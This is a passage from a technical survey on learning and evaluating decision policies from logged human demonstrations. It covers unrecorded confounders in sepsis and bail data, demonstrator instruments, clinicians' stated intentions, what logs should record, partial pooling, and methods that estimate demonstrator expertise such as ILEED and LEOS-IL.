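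Hormone replacement therapy shows that the problem can be serious in practice. In the Women's Health Initiative, an observational study suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In the parallel randomised trial, researchers stopped the treatment early because women receiving it were developing heart disease at a dangerously higher rate. One explanation for the conflicting results is that women who chose the therapy had healthier habits that the data didn't capture.

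Kallus and Zhou learned policies from the observational records of 48,458 women and tested them on data from 13,594 women in the trial. They used blood pressure as the outcome and added an artificial bonus for treatment, whose size they varied. With a moderate bonus, policies from standard methods did worse than treating nobody, while the robust method found an improvement at some values of Γ. When the bonus was large enough for nearly everyone to benefit, the robust method did worse than the standard ones because it treated too few women.

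### When hidden information affects many decisions

In a longer process, part of the state may be missing from the log at every step. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) divides the state into an observed and an unobserved part. The demonstrator's actions depend on both parts, but the new policy can use only the observed one.

Small biases can then build up quickly. In an example from Namkoong and colleagues, a run succeeds if a hidden coin toss lands heads, and the actions have no effect. The demonstrator takes action 1 slightly more often after heads. Their version of Γ compares the odds of an action in two cases that look the same in the log, so it would be 9 in the severity example. With Γ at 2, the demonstrator takes action 1 in 59% of decisions after heads and 41% after tails.

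| Decisions in a run | Success among runs that always take action 1 | True success rate of that policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 50% |
| 5 | 85% | 50% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 50% |

Although letting propensities depend on earlier actions corrects the error from multiplying pooled propensities, it doesn't help when demonstrators acted on unlogged information. Their earlier actions indicate what they probably knew, but that knowledge also predicts the outcome.

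Worst-case bounds widen for the same reason. Under the limit from Kallus and Zhou, each decision's weight can be wrong by a factor of up to Γ, so the weight of a run with H decisions can be wrong by a factor of up to Γ^H. If Γ is only 1.1, that factor is 2.6 after 10 decisions and about 93,000 after 120, the maximum number of hourly decisions in the septic shock study. A bound this wide is useless unless the analyst can assume more about the hidden information.

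Namkoong and colleagues make the problem manageable by assuming that hidden information affects only one decision, at a known step. Their main example is whether to give antibiotics to a patient who arrives with suspected sepsis. An unrecorded illness, such as undiagnosed heart failure, may influence that choice, but Namkoong and colleagues assume the team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

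A simple bound assumes the worst case for every return, multiplying positive returns by 1/Γ and negative returns by Γ. Namkoong and colleagues get a tighter bound by requiring the adjustments to average 1 among similar patients, so raising the weight of bad outcomes means lowering the weight of good ones. They calculate the bound by fitting an ordinary prediction model with a penalty that weights errors in one direction Γ times as heavily as errors in the other.

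They tested both bounds on a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions per patient, where giving antibiotics immediately was better. With a true Γ of 5, the tighter bounds ranked the policies correctly when the analyst allowed for any Γ up to 5.6, while the simple bounds did so only up to 1.75. In another simulation, of speech therapy for children with autism, a standard estimate ranked the worse treatment plan first. Under the new bounds, hidden information could explain that plan's apparent advantage.

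The method has trouble with runs of more than about ten decisions, because too few logged runs match the new policy. Namkoong and colleagues also leave open how to handle even two to five confounded decisions, which would require a different kind of optimisation. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives bounds for processes that never end and tests them on a small grid world. These bounds are based on long-run behaviour, so they may not apply to a hospital stay, which ends.

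Hidden information probably also affects decisions after the first. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues learned a treatment policy from sepsis records in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021). When patients were close to death, the policy nearly always recommended drugs to raise blood pressure, but clinicians gave them only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues explain that families often decide to stop extraordinary measures, but the training data didn't include those decisions. An algorithm could therefore attribute a death to the missing drug when staff had withheld it because the patient was dying.

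### Using the demonstrator as an instrument

Differences between demonstrators can sometimes help remove the bias, when the demonstrator serves as an instrument. An instrument is a variable that changes the treatment, is unrelated to the hidden confounders and affects outcomes "exclusively through treatment" (*Doubly robust estimation of optimal treatment regimes for survival data*, 2022). The doctor may be an instrument where patients see whichever doctor is free, as in many emergency departments.

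Suppose chance sends patients either to the expert, who treats the severe half, or to a colleague who treats everyone. The expert's patients have 82.5% survival and the colleague's have 77.5%. The standard estimate divides the difference in survival by the difference in treatment rates:

(77.5 − 82.5) / (1.0 − 0.5) = −10 points

This is the correct effect for mild patients, the only ones whose treatment depends on the doctor. It gives no information about the effect on severe patients, whom both doctors treat. An analyst who applied it to everyone would stop treating severe patients and lower their survival by 30 points.

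The estimate also assumes monotonicity, meaning that the doctor who treats more patients would treat everyone the other doctor would. If the colleague instead treated 60% of patients at random, 73.5% would survive, and the estimate would be (73.5 − 82.5) / 0.1, or −90 points, even though treatment lowers nobody's chance of survival by more than 10 points. With the original novice, who treats exactly half, the calculation would divide by zero. Differences in skill can violate monotonicity in practice, as with the radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia but also missed more of it.

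The doctor must also affect survival only through this treatment. This assumption fails if the expert also chooses better doses or notices complications sooner, which seems likely.

Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *A semiparametric instrumental variable approach to optimal treatment regimes under endogeneity*, show how to learn treatment rules from an instrument with two values. Under monotonicity, their method can find the best rule for patients whose treatment depends on the instrument, even without a record of who received treatment. In the example, survival is lower under the doctor who treats more, which shows that treatment harms those patients. Finding the best rule for all patients requires further assumptions. It would be enough if severity didn't change the effect of treatment, or didn't change how much the choice of doctor affected treatment, but in this example it changes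 both.

The best-known use of decision-maker assignment to test an algorithm concerns bail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tests whether an algorithm could decide better than judges which defendants to release before trial. The logs record whether released defendants committed crimes, but not what jailed defendants would have done. Judges may have jailed people because of something they saw in court that was never logged, so we can't infer the missing outcomes from the recorded facts alone.

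One of their strategies relies on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge 80. The researchers have the algorithm choose 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the stricter judge's 80. All of these people were released, so what they did is known. Keeping the number of releases equal also prevents a preference for leniency from looking like bad judgement.

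The comparison tests the lenient judge and the algorithm together, since the lenient judge had already jailed ten people. It can also only test jailing more people, because the data can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone the lenient judge had jailed.

In a policy simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These estimates depend partly on assumptions about what some people whom judges jailed would have done if released. Judges may also care about outcomes other than the crime the algorithm predicts, such as violence or racial inequity, although the simulated gains included less violent crime and smaller racial disparities.

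### Asking what the person would have done

A new policy can also use the hidden information without anyone recording it. Stensrud and colleagues propose asking the clinician what they intend to do and giving the algorithm the answer as an extra input. On the ward, the clinician's intention reveals whether a patient is severely ill.

The logs already contain this input, because clinicians who decide freely do what they intend. To use it, the analyst also needs to know what would happen if everyone received each action. That could come from a randomised trial, a suitable instrument or, in this example, the novice's random choices. Write Y(a) for a patient's outcome under action a, and let b be the other action. Then

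E[Y(a) | intends b] = { E[Y(a)] − P(intends a) × E[Y(a) | intends a] } / P(intends b)

Treating everyone gives 77.5% survival. The expert intends to treat half of the patients, of whom 70% survive. Treating the other half would therefore give (0.775 − 0.5 × 0.70) / 0.5 = 85% survival, the correct figure for mild patients. The table shows the results for each source of intentions.

| Who states the intention | Intention | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
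|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Treat | 70% | 40% |
| Expert | Don't treat | 85% | 95% |
| Novice | Either | 77.5% | 67.5% |
| Unnamed member of the pool | Treat | 73.75% | 53.75% |
| Unnamed member of the pool | Don't treat | 81.25% | 81.25% |

The best rule follows the expert's intentions and treats all of the novice's patients. It achieves 82.5% with the expert and 77.5% with the novice, or 80% on average. If the analyst doesn't know who stated each intention, the best rule achieves only 77.5%, no better than treating everyone. In this example, pooling makes the intentions useless, even though the expert's are very informative.

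Stensrud and colleagues prove that the best rule of this kind is at least as good as both the clinicians and the best rule based on logged information alone, because the rule could always follow the intention or always ignore it. This makes it possible to promise improvement over what people actually did, rather than over a policy estimated from their logs.

The best rule may even do the opposite of what the person intends. Stensrud and colleagues give the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century doctor who noticed that women sent to prestigious hospital wards because they expected complications were more likely to die of childbed fever. Doctors there often went from autopsies to operations without washing their hands. A rule that took the admitting doctors' intentions into account could have sent those women elsewhere.

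The guarantee assumes that people will form their intentions as they did when the data were collected. This may change if they know that an algorithm will use their answers, or if they learn that it often does the opposite of what they intend. The guarantee also no longer holds if a clinician overrides the final recommendation. A rule estimated from limited data may still do worse than the clinicians.

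Intentions are harder to collect over a series of decisions. In *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) point out that clinicians have little reason to think carefully about a choice they can't make. Their answers may also become less reliable after an algorithm has repeatedly contradicted them.

Their solution is to let the clinician decide freely until a handover to the algorithm seems worthwhile, which may happen at a different time for each patient. The clinician's actions before the handover show what the clinician intends. On the ward, the expert's first decision would reveal severity, and an algorithm that took over in the second hour could use that information. A handover rule can also have the algorithm take over immediately or never, so the best such rule is again at least as good as the clinicians alone or the ordinary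 algorithm alone.

Laurendeau and colleagues illustrate the approach with a trial of 630 patients with chronic back pain, who received one randomly assigned treatment at the start and another three months later. The trial didn't record what physicians would have recommended, so it can't show when to follow their advice. Laurendeau and colleagues therefore imagine adding data from 1,000 patients from the same population whose physicians chose the treatments. Combining the two sources could show when to follow the physician's first choice and let the algorithm make the second.

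## What should be recorded, and when is it worth modelling demonstrators separately?

Logs should record who made each decision, even if only as a code, because decisions can rarely be separated by person later without one. An analyst who has the codes can still pool everyone's decisions. Modelling people separately is worthwhile if they differ enough to change the conclusion and each has supplied enough data, both of which an analyst can check.

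### What each record makes possible

| Record | What an analyst can do with it |
|---|---|
| A code for each person | Estimate separate policies, weight people by their current share of the work, and run the tests described below |
| Date, time and session | Look for practice and fatigue, and use only recent logs |
| Experience | Base the reference on experts |
| The rule that assigns cases | Tell differences in behaviour from differences in cases |
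| What the person could see | Judge which facts could have influenced a decision |
| Recommendations and overrides | Tell the person's choices from a program's |

The rule for assigning cases to demonstrators is easy to overlook. *Finding Regions of Heterogeneity in Decision-Making via Expected Conditional Covariance* (Lim, Ji and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of judges who handle different types of charge. If some see only felonies, others see only misdemeanours, and the log omits the charge, the judges will seem to differ in leniency even if they would all decide the same case in the same way. If the log includes the charge, an analyst can compare judges who handle the same type. Not every judge has to see every type, as long as more than one judge sees each.

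A log should also record when information reached the screen. If a nurse takes a blood sample at 9:00 and the result appears at 10:00, a log with only the earlier time will make it look as though a doctor who acted at 9:30 ignored the result.

Logs should record a program's recommendations because people often accept them. If clinicians nearly always follow the program's advice, a policy estimated from their logs mostly copies the program, so a promise to match the clinicians is in effect about matching the program. In robot logs where a person sometimes takes over from a program, each action needs a label showing whether the person or the program chose it.

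### Privacy and incentives

Replacing names with codes gives limited privacy, because people's decisions can identify them. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise 1,100 online chess players from their moves. Given about 20 of a player's games, it identified the player correctly 89% of the time. Clinicians may be harder to recognise than chess players, but a hospital's shift schedule could also help identify them. Deleting the codes might therefore protect staff less than they expect, and the analyst would lose a lot of useful information.

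Individual records can also change the behaviour they describe. If managers judged doctors by raw death rates, the senior doctor from the earlier example, who took most of the severe cases, would have a reason to avoid them. Staff might also follow guidelines more strictly while observed, so the logs would no longer describe ordinary practice. A hospital could reduce these problems by keeping the key to the codes away from managers and ruling out its use in appraisals, provided staff believed it would keep to those rules.

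### Does knowing who acted improve predictions?

The most direct test of pooling is to hold out some trajectories and check whether the codes help predict the actions in them. In the first example of pooling, one clinician started vasopressin in 10% of 150 hours and another in 90% of 50 hours. The pooled probability is 0.3, so without the codes the best guess is always "don't start", which is right 70% of the time. Using the codes raises this to 90%.

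But accuracy can miss real differences. If the two clinicians started the drug in 10% and 40% of hours, "don't start" would be the best guess for both, and the codes wouldn't improve accuracy. A better measure is the average log probability the model gave to the action that occurred, which improves whenever the probabilities do.

*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) found that personal models predicted a player's moves 4–5% more accurately than the best model for any skill level, so a player's rating leaves out a good deal of their style. Tang and colleagues report that such models beat the general model only with about 5,000 games per player, and did worse with 1,000. If separate models fail to beat a pooled one, the reason may therefore be too little data rather than similar behaviour among the demonstrators.

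Lim and colleagues offer a method for logs with few cases per person:

1. Predict each decision from the case alone.
2. Split the decision-makers into those who chose an action more often than predicted and those who chose it less often.
3. Find the kinds of case where this split matters most.
4. Repeat the last two steps using only those cases.

They applied it to the first drug prescribed for type 2 diabetes, using 3,576 patients from 176 group practices. Practices disagreed most about patients with reduced kidney function, for whom the standard drug can be risky, and about another group with no obvious reason to avoid it. Among held-out patients in these groups, practices differed from the predicted prescribing rate by about 18 percentage points on average, compared with 10 points in random groups of patients.

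Much of both figures could be due to chance, since most practices had only a few held-out patients. An analyst can estimate how much by shuffling the decision-makers' codes and repeating the analysis, as Lim and colleagues did when choosing how large a group of cases to look for. If real differences remain in only a few kinds of case, the analyst can model decision-makers separately for those cases and pool them for the rest.

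### Do simulated runs look like the logged ones?

A pooled policy can predict single actions well and still produce unrealistic runs, so an analyst should also simulate runs and compare them with the logs. The comparison should cover the whole distribution of run lengths and costs, and how often a run switches between ways of doing the task. Averages aren't enough, since the pooled policies for the drips and the delivery van had the right averages but often produced runs unlike any nurse's or driver's.

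Without a simulator, an analyst can test whether earlier actions in a run help to predict the next one after accounting for the state. This test doesn't require codes. If earlier actions do help, the state leaves something out, which could be either the person's habits or something the person knew about the patient.

### Does the conclusion depend on one person?

In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) calculate how much removing each recorded step would change an estimate of a policy's value. They tested a policy for treating low blood pressure in intensive-care patients. It recommended the most common treatment among the 50 most similar records, so it was a kind of pooled policy. Of the 6,863 recorded steps, six changed the estimate by more than 5%, and one changed it by 29%. In that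 step, a patient's blood pressure seemed to plunge and nobody treated it. A specialist looked at the surrounding hours and judged that the reading was either an error or a harmless dip, and correcting it removed the step's influence on the estimate.

An analyst can do the same with everything one person logged. For importance sampling with fixed weights, leaving out person i changes the estimate by

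[Nᵢ / (N − Nᵢ)] × (v̂ − v̂ᵢ)

where v̂ is the average weighted return over all N runs and v̂ᵢ is the average over that person's Nᵢ runs. Suppose ten people log 100 runs each and all have an average return of 55. A new policy's estimated return is 60, but one person's runs average 150 after weighting and everyone else's average 50. Without that person, the estimate falls by 10 points to 50, and the new policy no longer beats the reference. (If the weights use the mixture's probabilities, the analyst has to recalculate them too, because the mixture changes when someone leaves it.)

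The result may still be right, since that person may be the only one who tried what the new policy recommends. But the claim of improvement then depends on one person's cases, so someone who knows the work should review them.

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how leaving out each robot demonstration would change a trained policy's success rate, without retraining the policy. It runs the policy 25 to 100 times and traces the successes and failures back to the demonstrations that most influenced the policy's actions. Discarding the demonstrations that contribute least does not always help. On the robomimic nut task, with operators of mixed skill, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, although about 15% of the demonstrations were enough on a simpler lifting task.

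### The price of separation

If ten people each supply a tenth of the trajectories, the margin that Simão and colleagues add for an estimated reference is √10 (about 3.2) times as wide for each person as for the group. Making the guarantee hold for all ten people at once means dividing the allowed chance of error δ′ by ten, which widens the margin by only another 1.5% on the 25-square grid.

A person's own record can become the better estimate of a single probability much sooner. Suppose the pooled probability of starting a drug is 0.3. A clinician's own frequency has a smaller average squared error than the pooled value after seven visits to the state if the clinician's true probability is 0.5, and after 92 visits if it is 0.35.

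### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise that gives more weight to a person's own record as it grows:

π̂ᵢ(a | s) = [Nᵢ(s, a) + k × π̂(a | s)] / [Nᵢ(s) + k]

The formula adds k imaginary visits in which the person acted like the group. If the pooled probability of starting the drug is 0.3 and k is 10, the estimate for a clinician who started it in four of five visits is (4 + 3) / 15, or 0.47, instead of 0.8. With 40 starts in 50 visits it would be 0.72, and with 400 in 500 it would be 0.79.

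The best k depends on how much people differ. At a pooled probability of 0.3, a k of 10 suits a group whose true probabilities have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, k should be about 83. An analyst can choose k by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out actions.

Partial pooling can also bring back novice mistakes. Suppose an expert never pushed in 20 visits to the state with the off-centre nut, where the pooled probability of pushing is 0.15. With k at 10, the expert's estimated probability of pushing becomes 0.05, and SPIBB would copy it if examples were scarce. Pulling the estimate towards other experts instead of towards everyone would avoid this. The proof by Simão and colleagues doesn't cover partial pooling directly either, because it assumes the estimated policy is the one that makes the logs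 most likely.

Tang and colleagues use a more elaborate version of the same idea. They first train a general chess model on individual players with long histories. For a new player, they find the most similar of these players, blend their styles, and adjust the result to the new player's games. The table shows how often each approach predicted the next move.

| Model of the new player | 20 games | 500 games |
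|---|---|---|
| General model for the player's rating | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| General model adjusted to the player | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Model of individuals, starting from the player's rating | 52.5% | 53.1% |
| Model of individuals, starting from similar players | 53.2% | 53.7% |

The gains look small partly because a player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position. Finding similar players helped more than knowing the player's rating, which suggests that an operator with little data should borrow data from people with a similar style, not just similar experience.

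### Hidden groups

If the logs have no demonstrator codes, an analyst can assume that the trajectories come from a few hidden groups, each with its own policy. The usual algorithm starts with a guess at each group's policy and calculates the probability that each trajectory came from each group. It then re-estimates the policies using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

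The groups inferred from the data may not be the real ones. Lim and colleagues note that the data don't always determine the best model when both the groups and their policies are unknown. Take the two inconsistent drivers, one of whom goes left 90% of the time and the other 10%. With one obstacle per run, half of the passes are on the left, which also fits a single driver who goes left half the time. With two obstacles, 41% of runs go left twice, which rules out the single driver. But it also fits a group that always goes left and makes 39% of the runs, alongside a group that goes left 18% of the time. Separating these two explanations requires a third obstacle, and even then it takes thousands of runs, because the two drivers would go left three times in 36.5% of runs and the two groups in 39.4%.

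Even a correct grouping doesn't show which group is better, or whether the groups are types of demonstrator. They may instead reflect differences in patients' conditions that nobody recorded.

### Estimating who is skilled

Some methods go further and estimate skill without rewards or ratings, but they still need to know which person produced each trajectory. An early one is ILEED, from Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. It assumes that everyone mixes the same optimal policy π* with random choice:

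πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) × π*(a | s) + [1 − ρᵢ(s)] / |A|

Here ρᵢ(s) is person i's expertise in state s, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect play, and |A| is the number of actions. The algorithm looks for the optimal policy and the levels of expertise that make the logs most likely. In the nut example, where experts never push and novices push 30% of the time, it would correctly identify realigning as optimal and estimate expertise at 1 for the experts and 0.4 for the novices.

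Differences between people make this possible. If everyone realigned 80% of the time, the data would fit either an optimal policy that does the same or one that always realigns, with everyone having an expertise of 0.6. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the optimal policy can be recovered if the model is right, the features that link skill in one state to skill in others are known, and those links are strong enough.

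ILEED assumes that errors are random, which is a serious weakness because it can rate a majority habit as skill. Suppose two operators always push, one always realigns, and all three log the same number of decisions. Under the model, the most likely explanation is that pushing is optimal and the third operator is guessing. The model cannot represent an operator who makes the wrong choice more often than a guesser would.

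Consistent demonstrations can be rated as skilled even when they are not the majority. If one operator alternates between two good grips and another always uses the same bad one, ILEED would choose the bad grip, because a single repeated action is easier to predict. Agia and colleagues saw a similar failure with quality scores that favour predictable demonstrations. In two thirds of their demonstrations, operators slid a bin under a shelf, and in the rest they picked it up and placed it there. After a hidden change in the bin's weight, sliding failed every time. The pick-and-place demonstrations had received lower scores because they were more varied, so policies trained on the selected data still tended to slide the bin. Selecting demonstrations by their effect on the robot's results raised success to 84–88%.

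ILEED's results with human data are mixed. On the robomimic nut task, its policies succeeded 66.4% of the time on average over seven combinations of operators, compared with 61.6% for cloning with memory. The gain was 7 to 8 points when the data came from two operators with the same skill label, 3 to 4 points when the data combined two labels, and zero when the data included all six operators. We would expect the opposite pattern if the benefit came from distinguishing skilled operators from unskilled ones. However, the larger datasets may have left less room for improvement, and each figure comes from only three training runs.

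### LEOS-IL

LEOS-IL, a later method from Pan and colleagues, drops the assumption of random errors. It assumes that everyone mixes one optimal and one suboptimal policy, both unknown, and learns to tell them apart as follows:

1. Guess each person's expertise, meaning the share of their actions that come from the optimal policy.
2. Train a classifier to predict who produced each state-action pair, and use the guesses to convert its answer into a score for how likely the action is to be optimal.
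3. Re-estimate each person's expertise as the share of their actions that score above 0.5, and repeat.
4. Start again if everyone's expertise comes out nearly the same.
5. Ask an expert to check a few actions, and reverse all the scores if they are the wrong way round.
6. Train a policy in a simulator with the scores as rewards, and refine the scores along the way.

For example, suppose two people with expertise of 0.9 and 0.1 supply equal amounts of data. If the classifier attributes an action to the better person with probability 0.9, the action must be optimal. If the probability is 0.5, the action is equally likely to be optimal or suboptimal. If both people had the same expertise, the classifier would give 0.5 for every action, so its output couldn't be used to tell which actions are optimal.

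The expert check is necessary because the method fits the data equally well if the labels "optimal" and "suboptimal" are swapped. The check would also correct the error about the two operators who always push. The method assumes that some actions almost certainly come from only one of the two policies, and it can't detect a mistake that everyone makes equally often.

Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on four simulated locomotion tasks. When the demonstrators' expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, it estimated each one's level almost exactly. On a task with a four-legged robot, it scored 6,085, compared with 1,744 for the best competing method without access to the true labels and 1,428 for ILEED. However, all six demonstrators were artificial mixtures of a fully trained program and an early version of it, exactly as the method assumes. ILEED also had to learn from the logs alone, without the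 simulator.

The researchers also gave LEOS-IL the rough share of the data that was optimal, which an analyst with human logs wouldn't know. In a harder test where the true share was 10%, the score fell from 5,932 to 1,757 when they assumed 20%.

Neither method guarantees improvement over the demonstrators. LEOS-IL is proven to find the optimal policy if the scores are exactly right and no policy can gain by concentrating on a few highly scored actions, but the proof gives no margin or confidence level for a finite dataset. ILEED can do worse than its demonstrators. It scored 0.89 when it learned from three fully competent simulated demonstrators who averaged 0.94.

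An analyst can still use either method to propose a policy, then test it on held-out runs against a reference chosen beforehand. Using estimated expertise to define the reference is riskier, because the promise would then be to match the demonstrators the algorithm rated as experts, and it may have misjudged them. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) makes its standard explicit. It values demonstrations by how much they help predict a small set of examples of the desired behaviour, so whoever picks those examples decides what counts as skill.

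### Which records and models suit which purpose

| Purpose | Records needed | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|
| Match the group's past average | Complete trajectories with rewards | Pooled policy |
| Produce realistic runs, or respect a limit on every run | Complete trajectories, including costs | Policy that also uses earlier actions or the cost so far |
| Replace one person | Codes, dates and the assignment rule | Partly pooled policy for that person, from recent logs |
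| Match competent practice | Codes, experience and the assignment rule | Policy estimated from experts, with everyone's logs showing what actions do |
| Train a robot without promising improvement | Codes and an outside check on quality | Expertise estimates, or selection by the robot's results |
| Look for differences in old logs without codes | Trajectories with several decisions each | Hidden groups, as a check on the pooled policy |

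None of these models corrects for information that influenced people's decisions but was not logged, so an analyst who suspects such information exists still needs sensitivity analysis.
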